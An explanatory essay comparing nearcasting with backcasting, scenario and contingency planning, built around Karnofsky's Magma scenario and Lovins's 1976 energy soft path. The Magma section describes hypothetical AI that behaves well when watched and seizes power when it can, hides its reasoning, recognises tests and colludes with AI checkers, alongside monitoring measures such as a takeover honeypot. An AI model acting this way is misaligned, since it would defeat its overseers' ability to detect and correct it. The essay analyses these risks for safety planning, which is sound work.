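# Nearcasting compared with backcasting, scenario planning and military contingency planning

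## Four ways of planning and what each takes from the present

Nearcasting is a way to plan for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for instance by automating scientific research. The planner supposes that such AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's and works out what people in that world should do. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2022 with the case of an AI developer one year from transformative AI. He modelled the word on "nowcast", an estimate of who would win an election if it were held today.

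Planners in other fields have decades of practice with the difficult question of how much of the present to include in a plan for a future that may look very different. Energy analysts set a target several decades away and work backwards from it (backcasting). Companies such as Shell write several accounts of how the world might develop (scenario planning), and armed forces prepare in peacetime for wars that may never come (contingency planning).

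### Where each method starts

In a nearcast, the planner adds one large event to today's world and keeps everything else roughly the same, including how companies train AI systems, the number of serious competitors, the laws, and the tools for checking what a model does. The planner then works out what to do in that situation, and from this can infer what is worth doing now.

A backcast starts from a desired future, and the planner works backwards to the steps that would reach it. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, divide the work into four steps. The participants set the bounds of the problem, describe the future they want, trace the paths that connect it with the present, and choose the policies that would start those paths. In practice, some analysts do reason back from the end point, as Wilson and colleagues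 point out, while others sketch a path forward from the present with the end point in mind. Amory Lovins used the approach in the 1970s for his "soft" energy path and called it backward-looking analysis. John Robinson, who credited Lovins, coined the term "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982), where he proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how a society could meet them.

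Scenario planners start from several scenarios, each an internally consistent account of how the world outside their control might develop, and test every candidate strategy against all of them. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, report that historians of the field generally credit the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American defence establishment in the 1940s and 1950s, with originating the method. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, became its best-known early practitioner. According to Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, Kahn and his co-author Wiener would not have used the word "scenario" for predictive work, though many people in the field now do.

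A contingency plan starts from a named event or opponent. Planners prepare it in advance for something that may not happen, and they commit forces or resources to it. The practice developed in nineteenth-century general staffs, especially Prussia's, whose officers drew up war plans against particular neighbours in peacetime. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the US armed forces' doctrine on joint planning, sets out the current American version in seven steps: initiate planning, analyse the mission, develop courses of action, wargame them, compare them, have the commander approve one, and write the plan or order. Staffs do contingency planning outside a crisis, usually on their own timetable. In crisis planning they follow the same steps, but events determine how much time they have.

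### Forecasts and conditional analyses

All four methods produce conditional analyses, though readers often mistake them for forecasts. A forecast is a claim about what will happen: "there is a 20% chance of transformative AI by the end of next year". A conditional analysis is a claim about what to do, or what would follow, if something happens: "if transformative AI arrives next year, the developer will need a way to test it that its present staff can run". Events can show whether a forecast was well judged, but they test a conditional claim only if its condition comes true.

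Börjeson and colleagues sorted studies of the future by which of three questions their users need answered: what will happen, what can happen, and how can a specific target be reached? *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) still uses these questions. Forecasters work on the first, scenario planners mostly on the second, and backcasters on the third. Nearcasts and contingency plans don't fit neatly into this scheme, because people make them to decide what to do if one particular thing happens, whether or not it is likely or wanted.

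The distinction matters most when someone objects that the event in a nearcast probably won't occur. The objection may be right, and still it leaves the analysis standing. It bears on how much to spend. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *G* the benefit of having prepared if it comes, and *C* the cost of preparing. If preparation has no other use, it pays when

*pG* > *C*.

If *p* is 5%, the benefit *G* has to exceed twenty times the cost *C*. A developer can learn a good deal about *G* and *C* from a nearcast but nothing about *p*, so it needs a separate forecast to set a budget.

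That dependence is uncomfortable because forecasts about AI have a mixed record. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, collected some of the evidence. One review of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the site's predictions narrowly beat chance. A review of a different set of AI questions was more favorable, but the reviewers agreed that such questions tend to be harder than most. In a long tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts argued for months without converging on the risk from AI. Convergence Analysis takes this as a reason to use scenario planning alongside forecasting, which seems proportionate. Weak forecasts make it unwise to rely entirely on one of them. Planners still need *p*, but it comes with wide error bars, so a plan that is worthwhile at 40% but not at 10% is fragile.

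### Two senses of anchoring on the present

Critics of nearcasting can say that it anchors on the present. That phrase covers two different things.

A planner may use today's facts as the starting point, such as how many safety researchers the developer employs, how much computing power it owns, and the fact that three rivals are within a few months of it. Any plan that someone is going to carry out needs this inventory, because it has to start from current conditions. A planner may also assume that today's conditions will persist, for example, that next year there will still be three rivals, the same regulators will be in charge, and the safety researchers will work in the same way. This is a prediction, and it can be false even when every item in the inventory is correct.

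A fact about the present is easily confused with an assumption that it will persist, since the same sentence ("the developer has three rivals") can express either. But a plan can rely heavily on present facts while aiming to break the present trend, as Damsø and colleagues did in their backcast for Zealand, a Danish region, to run entirely on renewable energy by 2050. They fixed the goal first, then compiled a full account of the region's energy use in 2008, arguing that planners can hardly specify future supply and demand without knowing the existing system. Demand was 96 petajoules in 2008, and they projected that it would reach 187 by 2050 if nobody intervened. They rejected that projection as a basis for the plan and instead counted on savings and efficiency measures that could reduce demand to 75 petajoules, against the 129 that local renewable sources could supply. They still assumed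 persistence when calculating how much land could grow fuel crops, holding food production at its current level for four decades.

American doctrine for contingency planning covers both senses in a single principle. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* states that planning requires an understanding of the environment "as it exists and as it changes", and that planners have to identify the assumptions they need in order to continue. Scenario planners decide item by item what will persist, holding some features of the present fixed across all their scenarios and varying others. Much of the skill lies in choosing which features to hold fixed.

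A nearcaster deliberately assumes that everything except the one event will stay as it is today. The planner states this assumption openly and can relax it later. It is more plausible over one year than over twenty, because most laws, institutions and companies will survive a year. But AI that is close to automating research will probably have begun to change the developer's own work, its rivals and its government's attention before the event happens, so the assumption that the world is "otherwise similar to today" is least plausible in the months that the nearcast is about.

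Status quo bias, a preference for the existing state of affairs beyond what its merits justify, is a different problem. In planning, people with this bias often expect continuity without asking for the kind of argument they would need to believe in a change. An explicit persistence assumption is not evidence of the bias, since somebody chose it and wrote it down. The bias does harm when people do not notice that they are making an assumption, as when Shell's managers took a particular future for granted around 1970.

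### A developer that expects transformative AI within a year

Suppose the leaders of an AI company expect their own laboratory to develop transformative AI within twelve months and want to know what to do. Their staff would do quite different work under each of the four methods.

| Method | Where the staff start | What they do | What they have at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearcast | The company as it is today, with transformative AI a year off | Go through the year decision by decision, using present methods, rivals and laws | A ranking of measures, including those to begin now |
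| Backcast | An acceptable state of the world after transformative AI | Work out what must be true at each earlier date | Dated milestones, or the finding that no path fits |
| Scenario planning | Several versions of the world outside the company | Try each strategy in every version | A record of where each strategy works and fails |
| Contingency plan | One event, such as the theft of the model | Assign people, computing power and authority, and agree on a trigger | A plan ready to carry out |

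Backcasting is further from its usual use here than the other three methods. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed it for changes over 20 to 100 years, and Wilson and colleagues give more than 30 years as a typical horizon. Over that time power stations wear out and owners replace them, so an analyst can design a different system and ask when each part would have to change. In twelve months, the company will still have nearly everything it has now. Wilson and colleagues also complain that backcasts often connect weakly with present policy, which is a problem for a company that has only a year and must work mostly with what already exists.

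The exercise could still be worth a few weeks, because the staff would have to say what success would be. Writers on AI governance use the phrase "theory of victory" for an account of how the world avoids an existential catastrophe from AI, and Convergence Analysis notes that far fewer of these exist than accounts of how things go wrong. It also proposes a demanding test for them. An end state that leaves a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year carries a risk of about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though the annual risk looks tolerable. A developer that aimed only to get through its first release safely would not have described an end state in this sense. If the staff work backwards from a better one and find that a necessary step takes three years, they have learned that the company needs more time or a less ambitious goal for the first year.

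Scenario planners would make the premise one column of a table. Convergence Analysis builds such a table from two published sets of scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek distinguished three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board): about five years, about twenty years, and business as usual. The AI company Anthropic distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how hard it is to make AI safe. Combining the two sets gives nine scenarios. The company in this example would rescale the timelines to, say, one year, five years and longer, and then test a strategy such as "stop all other projects and move everyone to safety testing" in each scenario. That strategy may be the company's best option if transformative AI comes within a year and safety is hard, but if it comes much later, the company may have given up its revenue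 and its place in the field for little benefit.

Combining the two dimensions also shows things that neither shows alone. Convergence Analysis observes that if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier arrival might be preferable to a later one, even though a later arrival looks better when timing is considered by itself.

Scenario tables quickly become too large to work through. Hua and Belfield, in a study of EU competition law that Convergence Analysis discusses, chose dimensions that yield 486 combinations. They considered the dimensions mostly one at a time, which misses the interactions between them. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 dimensions with more than 15 million combinations, then surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the answers to four clusters. Their scenarios are therefore only as good as expert forecasts of AI, although scenario planning was supposed to make such forecasts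 less important. With a year to go, a table of nine cells that the leadership has actually argued about is probably more useful than either approach.

Of the four methods, contingency planning requires the least imagination and the most commitment. The staff choose one event, such as an internal test that shows the model deceiving its evaluators, and decide in advance who may halt the training run, what evidence is enough, and which machines and people to assign to the investigation. The plan doesn't predict whether the event will happen or define the company's wider aims. Military planners distinguish contingency planning from crisis planning, and by that distinction the staff have to finish this work before the event. Once the test result is in, the same people will have to make the same decisions under pressure from competitors, investors and perhaps a government. They can still do this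 calmly in the year before transformative AI, and a nearcast is one way to identify which events deserve a plan.

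## Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast of an AI developer one year from transformative AI

As a grantmaker, Karnofsky thought that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, but he struggled to name actions that would help, because an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop can do harm under another. For example, someone who worries most about a race between developers will want them all to slow down, while someone who worries most about which developer wins may want a favoured one to go faster. Such disagreements are hard to settle when the technology may be decades away and nobody knows what the world will look like by then. Karnofsky therefore proposed, in *AI strategy nearcasting* (posted on the forum LessWrong on 25 August 2022), to assume a particular state of the world and see what followed.

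Karnofsky first considers how the developer can make its AI safe, then when it should release the AI, and then what people could usefully do today. Finally, he relaxes his assumptions.

### The world he fixed

The developer is a fictional company called Magma, which Karnofsky borrowed from an analysis by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. Magma's leaders have good reason to think that within about a year they can build AI that can automate scientific and technological research. They expect to train it using a method Cotra called human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people approve or disapprove of the system's work on a wide range of tasks, and training makes the approved behaviour more likely.

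The nearcast also assumes that Magma can delay deploying a system by 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe one in the meantime. This could be because Magma has a large lead in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is. Most of the advice takes months to carry out, so it depends heavily on this assumption.

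The world is otherwise much like that of 2022. Developers may have found better model designs, but they still train by trial and error and can say little about what goes on inside a model. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy. It can't yet fully automate research, and it hasn't pushed economic growth above 30% a year, which would be very roughly ten times the current rate.

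Karnofsky saw that these assumptions are in tension. If the world still looks like today's and transformative AI is a year off, the change must be extremely fast (a "fast takeoff"). He expected the transition to be much faster than most people imagine but not quite this fast, and he named speed as a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. He kept the scenario partly because it is easier to think about one momentous decision, such as whether to deploy a very powerful system, than about the twentieth decision that year to ship something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. He hoped to reason from the single decision to the series. That step needs its own argument, because a company that would stop everything for one momentous decision may well approve twenty small ones.

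### Making Magma's systems safe

Four days later, in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) addressed alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. He takes from Cotra the premise that the most direct route to transformative AI would produce systems that try to overpower humanity. Penalising observed bad behaviour would not reliably prevent this, because a capable system could learn to behave well under observation and misbehave only when it could succeed.

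Magma faces what Karnofsky calls action risk, the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe. If it holds back, it faces inaction risk, the chance that someone less careful causes one. Its main goal is to reduce the danger from less careful developers without creating the same danger itself. Safe and powerful AI would help, for example by patching security holes that a hostile system would exploit, speeding up alignment research, or helping governments monitor one another's projects.

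A system that is safe in this sense should answer straightforward questions honestly, let people alter it or shut it down, and help them follow its reasoning. Karnofsky illustrates the last property with a request for a better solar panel. One system might issue factory instructions that work but nobody understands, while another might explain the engineering so well that a team could build the panel themselves. Magma should want the second system. Karnofsky doesn't think any known method clearly and robustly trains these properties, so he suggests trying for all of them.

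Much of his list concerns better supervision. Magma's staff can break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check, or have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They can also use adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the system out of it. A footnote gives some arithmetic. Suppose Magma finds and trains away bad behaviour in the worst 1% of cases, then in the worst 1% of those, and continues for five rounds. In some sense it has then dealt with the worst

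0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

of the behaviour that would turn up if training went on long enough. But the risk after deployment may be much higher than one in ten billion, because deployment can bring opportunities that training never contained, including real chances to take power.

For that reason Magma has to keep testing whether its methods work. It could take AI-written code that has already passed review and examine it with a hundred times the usual effort. It could also put a system in a virtual environment, instruct it to help weaker AIs there, and give it a chance to seize control. Magma would commit to spending $10 million on running the environment whatever the system did, and would not penalise a takeover. This would give a system with hidden aims a reason to act on them where people could see. The test only suits a system too weak to escape into the real world, and even that system might hold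 back in the hope that a later AI would reward it. Karnofsky also suggests keeping some tools out of training. Rewarding a system for internal states that look honest may teach it to disguise them, so a reading is harder to game if Magma uses it only as a test.

Karnofsky puts the most hope in having AI systems check one another, though a good deal of the uncertainty also lies there. A checker that resembles the system it examines may notice a deception that people would miss. But people still have to decide which system is right when two disagree, and the systems might collude. Magma, the AI developer in the nearcast, can make collusion harder by giving the systems different abilities, incentives and information.

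Karnofsky ends with little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%, a wide range given that he has already fixed the company, the training method and the deadline. Two researchers who later worked through the same scenario gave Magma a 25% and a 56% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. They also thought that doubling the effort put into reducing the risk would change it by only about 3% and 0.4% of its size, which is less encouraging than Karnofsky's conclusion that taking the risk more seriously would probably reduce it. Sharing a scenario evidently doesn't make people agree on how hard alignment is, but it does make it easier to find where they disagree, for instance on whether a human judge can tell which of two arguing systems is telling the truth.

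### When to deploy

In a further post, Karnofsky considers how and when Magma should deploy powerful AI when nobody is sure how safe it is or how close the other developers are. He adds a second actor, a hypothetical International AI Agency that tracks AI projects and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body backed by a treaty. He assumes that Magma and the agency both act well and trust each other, but grants that in practice they might not.

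At first nobody has AI that is both transformative and safe. Magma works on alignment, guards its models against theft, and looks for agreements with other developers, even mergers, that would ease the pressure to race. It also publishes evidence about the risk and about which safety methods work. The agency monitors projects and presses careless developers to improve. Magma and the agency can freely share knowledge that mainly makes AI safer, but should share knowledge that would help a careless developer catch up only with trusted parties. A lot of research does both, so Karnofsky expects them to decide case by case.

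Once Magma has a system it can trust, it has to protect the world from everyone else's systems. It deploys its own system widely for defence, uses it to improve alignment methods, and tries to stay ahead so that safe AI outmatches unsafe AI. Karnofsky writes that this could fail if alignment methods stop working on stronger systems, careless developers pull ahead, or attackers do catastrophic damage even against defenders with several times their resources.

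In that case he would have the agency ask governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including a credible threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might even support deploying a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, if others were about to deploy something worse. He sets a high bar for this because developers will be inclined to believe that the world is better off if they act first.

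If all goes well, the danger from misaligned AI eventually becomes very low. The main worry is then that people will misuse AI that obeys them, for example to seize power.

### From Magma back to the present

Magma could not do most of this if it started in its final year. An agency that monitors AI projects needs ways to judge how dangerous a project is and people whom both companies and governments trust. Karnofsky thought work on both should arguably have begun already, though he advised against pushing for a regulator in 2022. He wanted AI companies to build extremely strong security, prepare legal arrangements for sharing information with trusted competitors, and set internal rules for keeping new capabilities quiet. He also wanted them to find out which officials would give them a fair hearing, because a clumsy warning might only persuade a government to deploy its own AI before its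 rivals did.

These recommendations depend on the scenario to different degrees. Protection against theft is useful under almost any timetable or training method. A plan to use a lead for extra testing is much less useful if five developers are level and none can wait without falling behind. Relaxing the assumptions would separate the two kinds of advice. Karnofsky promised to do this in later posts, by imagining that transformative AI took longer and came from different techniques. On his blog, Cold Takes, he describes the same sequence of looking first at the situation that is closest to today's and easiest to picture, then asking how that picture might be wrong. Until someone completes the second step, readers can't easily tell which recommendations apply only to Magma.

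### The arguments for planning this way

Karnofsky offered three benefits of nearcasting and called all of them speculative. One is that a nearcast gives planners a starting point. They have a definite answer for a world like today's and can ask which expected changes would alter it. This modest claim seems right, as long as planners do ask that question. The approach works best when the changes are few. If the training method, the number of rivals and the role of government all change together, correcting Magma's plan one item at a time may be slower than writing a new one.

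Karnofsky's more ambitious argument is about the stakes. He notes that if transformative AI comes especially soon, a nearcast's assumptions are especially likely to hold. People will also have little time to react, so thinking done in advance will be especially valuable. Such an early arrival would probably surprise most of the world, so the few people already paying attention could have an outsized effect.

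All this supports giving early worlds more weight than their probability alone would justify. But if early arrival has a 10% chance, preparation must be worth more than nine times as much in early worlds as in later ones for the early worlds to outweigh all the later ones together. The argument also assumes that preparation can still achieve something in the time available. A research programme that needs five years has almost no value to a company with one year left, but it could be very valuable if transformative AI is twenty years away. A funder who planned only for Magma would never pay for it. The argument therefore doesn't justify ignoring later worlds. Karnofsky didn't propose ignoring them, but a planner who never goes on to relax the nearcast's assumptions is effectively ignoring those worlds.

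Karnofsky also hoped that repeated nearcasts would provide a kind of feedback. People could ask every few years what to do if transformative AI were imminent, and learn from how the answers changed. He thought this would be a better feedback loop than most of what AI strategy has, though he wouldn't call it "great" or even "good". *Planning for extreme AI risks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has since provided a second attempt to compare. It again features a developer called Magma in a world like the present, which is now early 2025. Magma is within a few months of the frontier, whereas Karnofsky had made it the leading developer. In this scenario, AI can automate AI research within three years at the latest, and Magma thinks that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

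Comparing Karnofsky's plan with Redwood's shows what analysts came to assume, but not whether either plan would have worked, because the event that would test them hasn't happened. Their advice may also differ because the plans have different authors. Shell's experience in the 1980s offers some evidence on the separate question of whether repeating such exercises improves people's judgment.

Karnofsky's main reservation was that people are arguably bad at hypothetical reasoning in general, and that most of humanity's impressive knowledge comes from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. In defence of nearcasting, he said that the evidence against past futurists is weaker than people suppose, and that few of them used what now looks like good practice, such as putting numbers on their predictions. He also thought some features of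 the future are far easier to foresee than others. For example, one can expect average global temperatures to rise over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

It is hard to tell which parts of Magma's story are more predictable, like the climate, and which are less so, like the weather. Karnofsky was more confident predicting what a technology will make possible than predicting which products people will use or how they will live. By that standard, the claim that human feedback can accidentally reward deception is more reliable than the claim that Magma will be 6 to 24 months ahead of its rivals, since that lead depends on how companies behave.

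A commenter on the first post objected to the name "nearcasting". Karnofsky had pointed out that an election nowcast answers an easier question than a forecast of the actual result. The commenter replied that nowcasting is credible because people who nowcast elections or the weather have a record of successful forecasts, get fairly quick feedback, and extrapolate only slightly from that record. Nearcasters have no such record or feedback, so the commenter thought the name's resemblance to "nowcasting" was unjustified and proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead.

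The commenter is right that a nearcast has weaker evidence behind it than an election nowcast, which uses polls of real voters and can be checked against many past elections. Nobody has yet observed a company in Magma's position. The comparison still holds for the idea of answering an easier question first, which is all Karnofsky claimed for it. The name may still lead readers to trust a nearcast more than they should. SPARTA would avoid that problem, but it describes the scenario as the absence of radical transformation, which doesn't fit a company about to automate scientific research.

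### Compared with the older methods

Karnofsky's nearcast has something in common with each of the older methods. Like a backcaster, he infers present tasks from later needs. For example, he argues that someone should now be training staff for the agency that Magma will want. He also has a kind of end state, the period when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat, but he sets no dates or milestones for reaching it. Like a contingency planner, he prepares for one event and asks what particular organisations should do about it. Like scenario planners, he tries to keep his story internally consistent, though he tells only one story.

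Considering a second scenario can change the advice considerably. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes one path on which artificial general intelligence arrives in a world much like the present, with the main decision-making institutions largely unchanged. Preparing to automate safety research then looks especially important, and many other preparations can wait. On another path, AI has already sped up the economy. By the time anyone can build artificial general intelligence, AI is a much bigger political issue than it is now, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. Magma is on the first path. A developer on the second might find that its government already has firm views about AI, based on issues that have little to do with AI takeover.

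Karnofsky also largely leaves out how competing companies and governments might react to Magma. He considers the AI's reactions in much more detail, treating it as a strategic opponent that may recognise a test, hide its reasoning or collude with its checkers, and much of his alignment advice is based on how it might respond. He accounts for rivals mainly by assuming that Magma can wait 6 to 24 months. But a visible delay could encourage a competitor to hurry, or a government to take control of the company, and either response would change how long the delay could last.

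The plan also lacks signposts, which are observations that would show an assumption beginning to fail. Karnofsky comes close by having Magma employ a team to keep estimating the odds of catastrophe, but he doesn't say how high the odds must be for the company to stop. He also mostly pictures the international agency as a flexible body that relies on its reputation, with no duty to take a set action when a verifiable event occurs. This leaves room for judgment in an unprecedented situation. But if Magma's lead shrank from a year to a month, its leaders would have to use some of that month to recognise the change and agree on what it meant.

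## Energy backcasts since 1976 and how their target years turned out

Karnofsky's nearcast has an end state but no dates, so nobody can check whether events are on schedule. Energy planners who worked backwards did set dates, and the best-known of their plans has now reached its final year. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), published in *Foreign Affairs*, sketched how the United States could get virtually all of its energy from renewable sources by 2025. Lovins was then a consultant physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain.

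### Lovins's two paths

Americans used about 75 quads of energy a year in 1976. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, roughly the energy in 170 million barrels of oil.) Most official projections put this at 130 to 170 quads by 2000, a rise of 2.3% to 3.5% a year. Official planners thought the economy could hardly grow unless energy use grew with it, and they wanted to import as little oil as possible. They therefore proposed to expand coal mining, offshore and Arctic drilling, and nuclear power simultaneously. Lovins called this the hard path. By his account, the country would have 450 to 800 reactors, 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations and 1,000 to 1,600 new coal mines by 2000.

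Under his alternative, the soft path, Americans would use energy much more efficiently and switch to what he called soft technologies. They would burn some fossil fuel in cleaner and often smaller plants until those technologies could take over. Total energy use would grow by about 1% a year until 2000 and then gradually decline.

| | Hard path | Soft path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total use in 2000 | 130 to 170 quads | About 95 quads |
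| Total use by 2025 | Still rising | Lower than in 2000 |
| Sources in 2000 | Coal, nuclear power, oil and gas | Oil, gas and coal, with soft technologies growing fast |
| Sources in 2025 | Mainly coal and nuclear power | Soft technologies for virtually everything |

Official projections usually stopped at 2000. Lovins extended the hard path to 2025 himself and said exactly how he did so was unimportant. The path's last 25 years show where he thought official policy was heading, so it would be unfair to score them as a government forecast.

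Soft technologies run on renewable flows such as sunlight, wind and plant matter. They are varied and fairly simple, and they suit the task in both scale and energy quality. To explain energy quality, Lovins started from what people want, such as a warm room or a moving car, and asked what kind of energy would provide it. About 58% of the energy Americans consumed at the point of use went to heat, roughly half of it below the boiling point of water, and 38% went to motion, mostly in vehicles. Only about 8% had to be electricity, and Lovins compared using such high-grade energy to warm a room to "cutting butter with a chainsaw". Electricity already met 13% of needs, and generating it took 29% of the country's fossil fuel because power stations lose about two-thirds of their fuel's energy as waste heat.

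To work backwards from 2025, he had to show that each part of the end state could be big enough to do its job. For transport he proposed alcohol and other fuels from farm, forest and city waste. American brewers and winemakers already produced 5% as many gallons a year as the oil industry produced of gasoline, and a gallon of gasoline holds 1.5 to 2 times as much energy as a gallon of alcohol. At the more favourable ratio, a fuel industry ten times the size of the drinks industry would replace

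10 × 0.05 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.33,

or a third, of the gasoline. At the less favourable ratio it would have to be about 14 times the size. If vehicles also became three times as efficient, that third would cover all of the country's transport.

Lovins also considered the order of the steps. A neighbourhood could begin by piping waste heat into hot-water tanks, and years later heat the same tanks with solar collectors. Giant power stations could not be reused in this way, and they took money and time that the soft path needed. He estimated that a nuclear plant cost $200,000 to $300,000 per daily barrel of oil equivalent delivered, whereas most ways of saving a daily barrel cost less than $8,000. He concluded that the country could not follow both paths and had to choose soon.

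### Robinson's method

Robinson turned Lovins's principles into a six-step procedure in *Energy backcasting* and elaborated it in 1990. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, describes the early soft-path studies as a response to the energy forecasting of the time. Forecasters extrapolated the growth in consumption and then looked for large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to supply it. This method assumes that present trends and the policies that produced them will continue. As late as 1972, according to Lovins, two federal agencies were forecasting demand without allowing for conservation or higher prices. Officials who read such a forecast would see a need for more power stations, but not that a different policy could have led to a different level of demand. If they built the stations and kept energy cheap, they would help make the forecast come true.

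Robinson therefore began with the goal. In the 1990 version of his method, the analyst

1. decides what the study is for;
2. sets goals, constraints and targets for the future system;
3. describes the present system and what flows through it;
4. specifies the outside conditions that the study takes as given, such as population growth;
5. constructs scenarios of a future system that meets the goals;
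6. works out the social, economic and environmental effects of each scenario.

Most of the work in an energy study is constructing the scenarios. The analyst models the economy of the end year and calculates its energy demand. If the result is physically inconsistent or has bad side effects, the analyst revises the scenario. Robinson wanted to compare the feasibility and consequences of different futures, not to produce a blueprint.

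Robinson's list has no separate step for working backwards, even though the method is called backcasting. Some later versions include one, but Quist found that it was still the least developed part of the approach. Geurs and van Wee describe the purpose of backcasting as finding out whether the desired future is physically possible and what policies would lead there. Physical possibility can be calculated, as Lovins did for alcohol. The choice of policies depends on what governments, companies and households will agree to do, and Robinson's steps help less with that. He also left open who should choose the goals.

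Forecasts are still useful in backcasting. Quist reports that two later contributors, Höjer and Mattsson, compare the most reliable forecasts with the desired future and backcast only if the forecasts fall short of it. The analyst then bases the plan on the goal, not the forecasts.

### The soft path in 2000 and 2025

In *Energy Surprises for the 21st Century*, Lovins and Lotspeich (1999) plotted yearly consumption totals from the US Energy Information Administration against both paths and found that actual use was slightly below the soft one. In 2000, the country used a little under 100 quads, a few more than Lovins's 95 and at least 30 fewer than most official projections. It also had only about a hundred reactors. Critics who had called Lovins wildly optimistic about energy efficiency were wrong about total use.

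How much credit Lovins deserves depends partly on who else got it right. He cited a June 1976 estimate by the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, directed by the reactor pioneer Alvin Weinberg. Its analysts expected 101 to 126 quads in 2000 and thought the lower end more probable. They assumed far less conservation than Lovins did, and came close mainly because they accounted for changes in population and the economy. A US National Research Council panel was meanwhile considering projections as low as 70 quads, including solar energy, a figure that proved much too low. The total for 2000 is therefore good evidence against the official extrapolations, but weaker evidence that the country had taken Lovins's path.

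A total can also come out right for the wrong reasons, because

energy use = GDP × energy per dollar of GDP.

If the economy doubles while energy per dollar falls by 35%, energy use rises by a factor of 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, from 75 quads to about 98. An economy that grew by only half while energy per dollar fell by 13% would also reach about 98 quads, with much less improvement in efficiency. Neither calculation depends on which fuels people burn, so scoring the soft path fairly requires looking at energy per dollar and the fuel mix separately.

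In 1976 Lovins thought that Americans could double the efficiency of their energy use by 2000 or shortly after. Lovins and Lotspeich report that energy use per dollar of output fell by more than 35% between 1973 and 1999. With a 35% fall, each unit of energy supports 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as much output, so the country had come roughly halfway to doubling. The comparison is imprecise, since energy per dollar also falls when an economy shifts from making steel to providing services. From 2000 to 2025 the economy grew by more than half while total energy use stayed roughly level, so by this rough measure efficiency did double, somewhat later than Lovins had hoped.

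It is less clear that soft-path policies caused the energy savings. Energy became much more expensive after the 1973 oil shock, which gave people a reason to save it whatever their government did. By Lovins and Lotspeich's own account, savings were rapid when prices were at record highs and stagnated between 1986 and 1996. But they argue that price explains only part of the savings. In the 1990s electricity cost about half as much in Seattle as in Chicago, yet Seattle was saving it twice as fast, which they attribute to a municipal utility that helped its customers save. Two cities can't settle the question, but the example fits Lovins's original claim that institutions, more than technology, kept Americans from using energy efficiently.

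Lovins's chart was badly wrong about the fuel mix. It showed soft technologies producing more energy than nuclear electricity from the 1990s, even on the most optimistic federal estimates of nuclear growth. In 1999, he and Lotspeich conceded that renewable energy was only slowly regaining momentum. In 2025, his end year, oil, gas and coal still supplied roughly four-fifths of American energy, and the country was still running its nuclear reactors. He had also pictured total energy use declining after 2000, which had not happened.

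Lovins and Lotspeich blame federal hostility, including cuts of more than 90% in research budgets, for delaying renewables by a decade. That delay can explain only part of the gap, because a plan running ten years late should have been well into its final stage by 2025, and the United States was nowhere near it. Damsø and colleagues, following the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, argue more generally that switching to renewables is considerably harder than people commonly realise because it requires fundamentally reshaping the energy infrastructure. Lovins had also been too optimistic about how fast people replace things, and he remained so. In the same 1999 article, he and Lotspeich wrongly predicted that ultralight, ultra-efficient cars would win major market shares by 2005 to 2010.

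### Three Dutch backcasts up to ten years later

Many later backcasts have not yet reached their target years, so researchers can only study what has happened so far. In the early 1990s Dutch planners began using a participatory version, in which companies, ministries, researchers and interest groups help work out the desired future and the first steps towards it. Quist compared three of these projects five to ten years after they ended, and later reported the research with Thissen and Vergragt in a journal article, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011).

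All three projects concerned food, and their organisers wanted to meet people's needs with about a twentieth of the environmental burden by around 2040. In one, from 1993 to 1997, participants planned for attractive meat substitutes. According to a TU Delft (2007) lecture, their vision was to replace 40% of meat by 2040. Another project from the same years was about combining farming with nature conservation, water management and recreation, and included a pilot in the Winterswijk region. In the third, from 1998 to 2000, participants developed three alternative visions of how households might eat.

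Quist looked for networks of people who had started new activities and found money for them, and asked whether the original vision still guided what they did. He also looked for signs that new practices had become normal, or that established interests were resisting them. He did not try to measure whether the Dutch were eating less meat.

The meat substitutes project had led to a research programme on protein foods, which attracted €1.5 million in outside funding. Companies had invested an estimated €5 million to €10 million in products and supply chains, and one of them, the dairy company Campina, had brought a meat substitute to market. The land use project had led to a follow-up programme in Winterswijk, worth another €5 million to €10 million, in which 50 to 100 organisations took part. Other regions had repeated the exercise and developed their own visions. The household project led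 to a few funding proposals, and the networks behind them dissolved when funders rejected them.

Even the successful projects had produced only niches after almost a decade. The Ministry of Agriculture had stopped actively supporting meat substitutes, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important. A niche may be a reasonable result a quarter of the way to a distant goal, but it would also be the likely result if the goal were never going to be reached.

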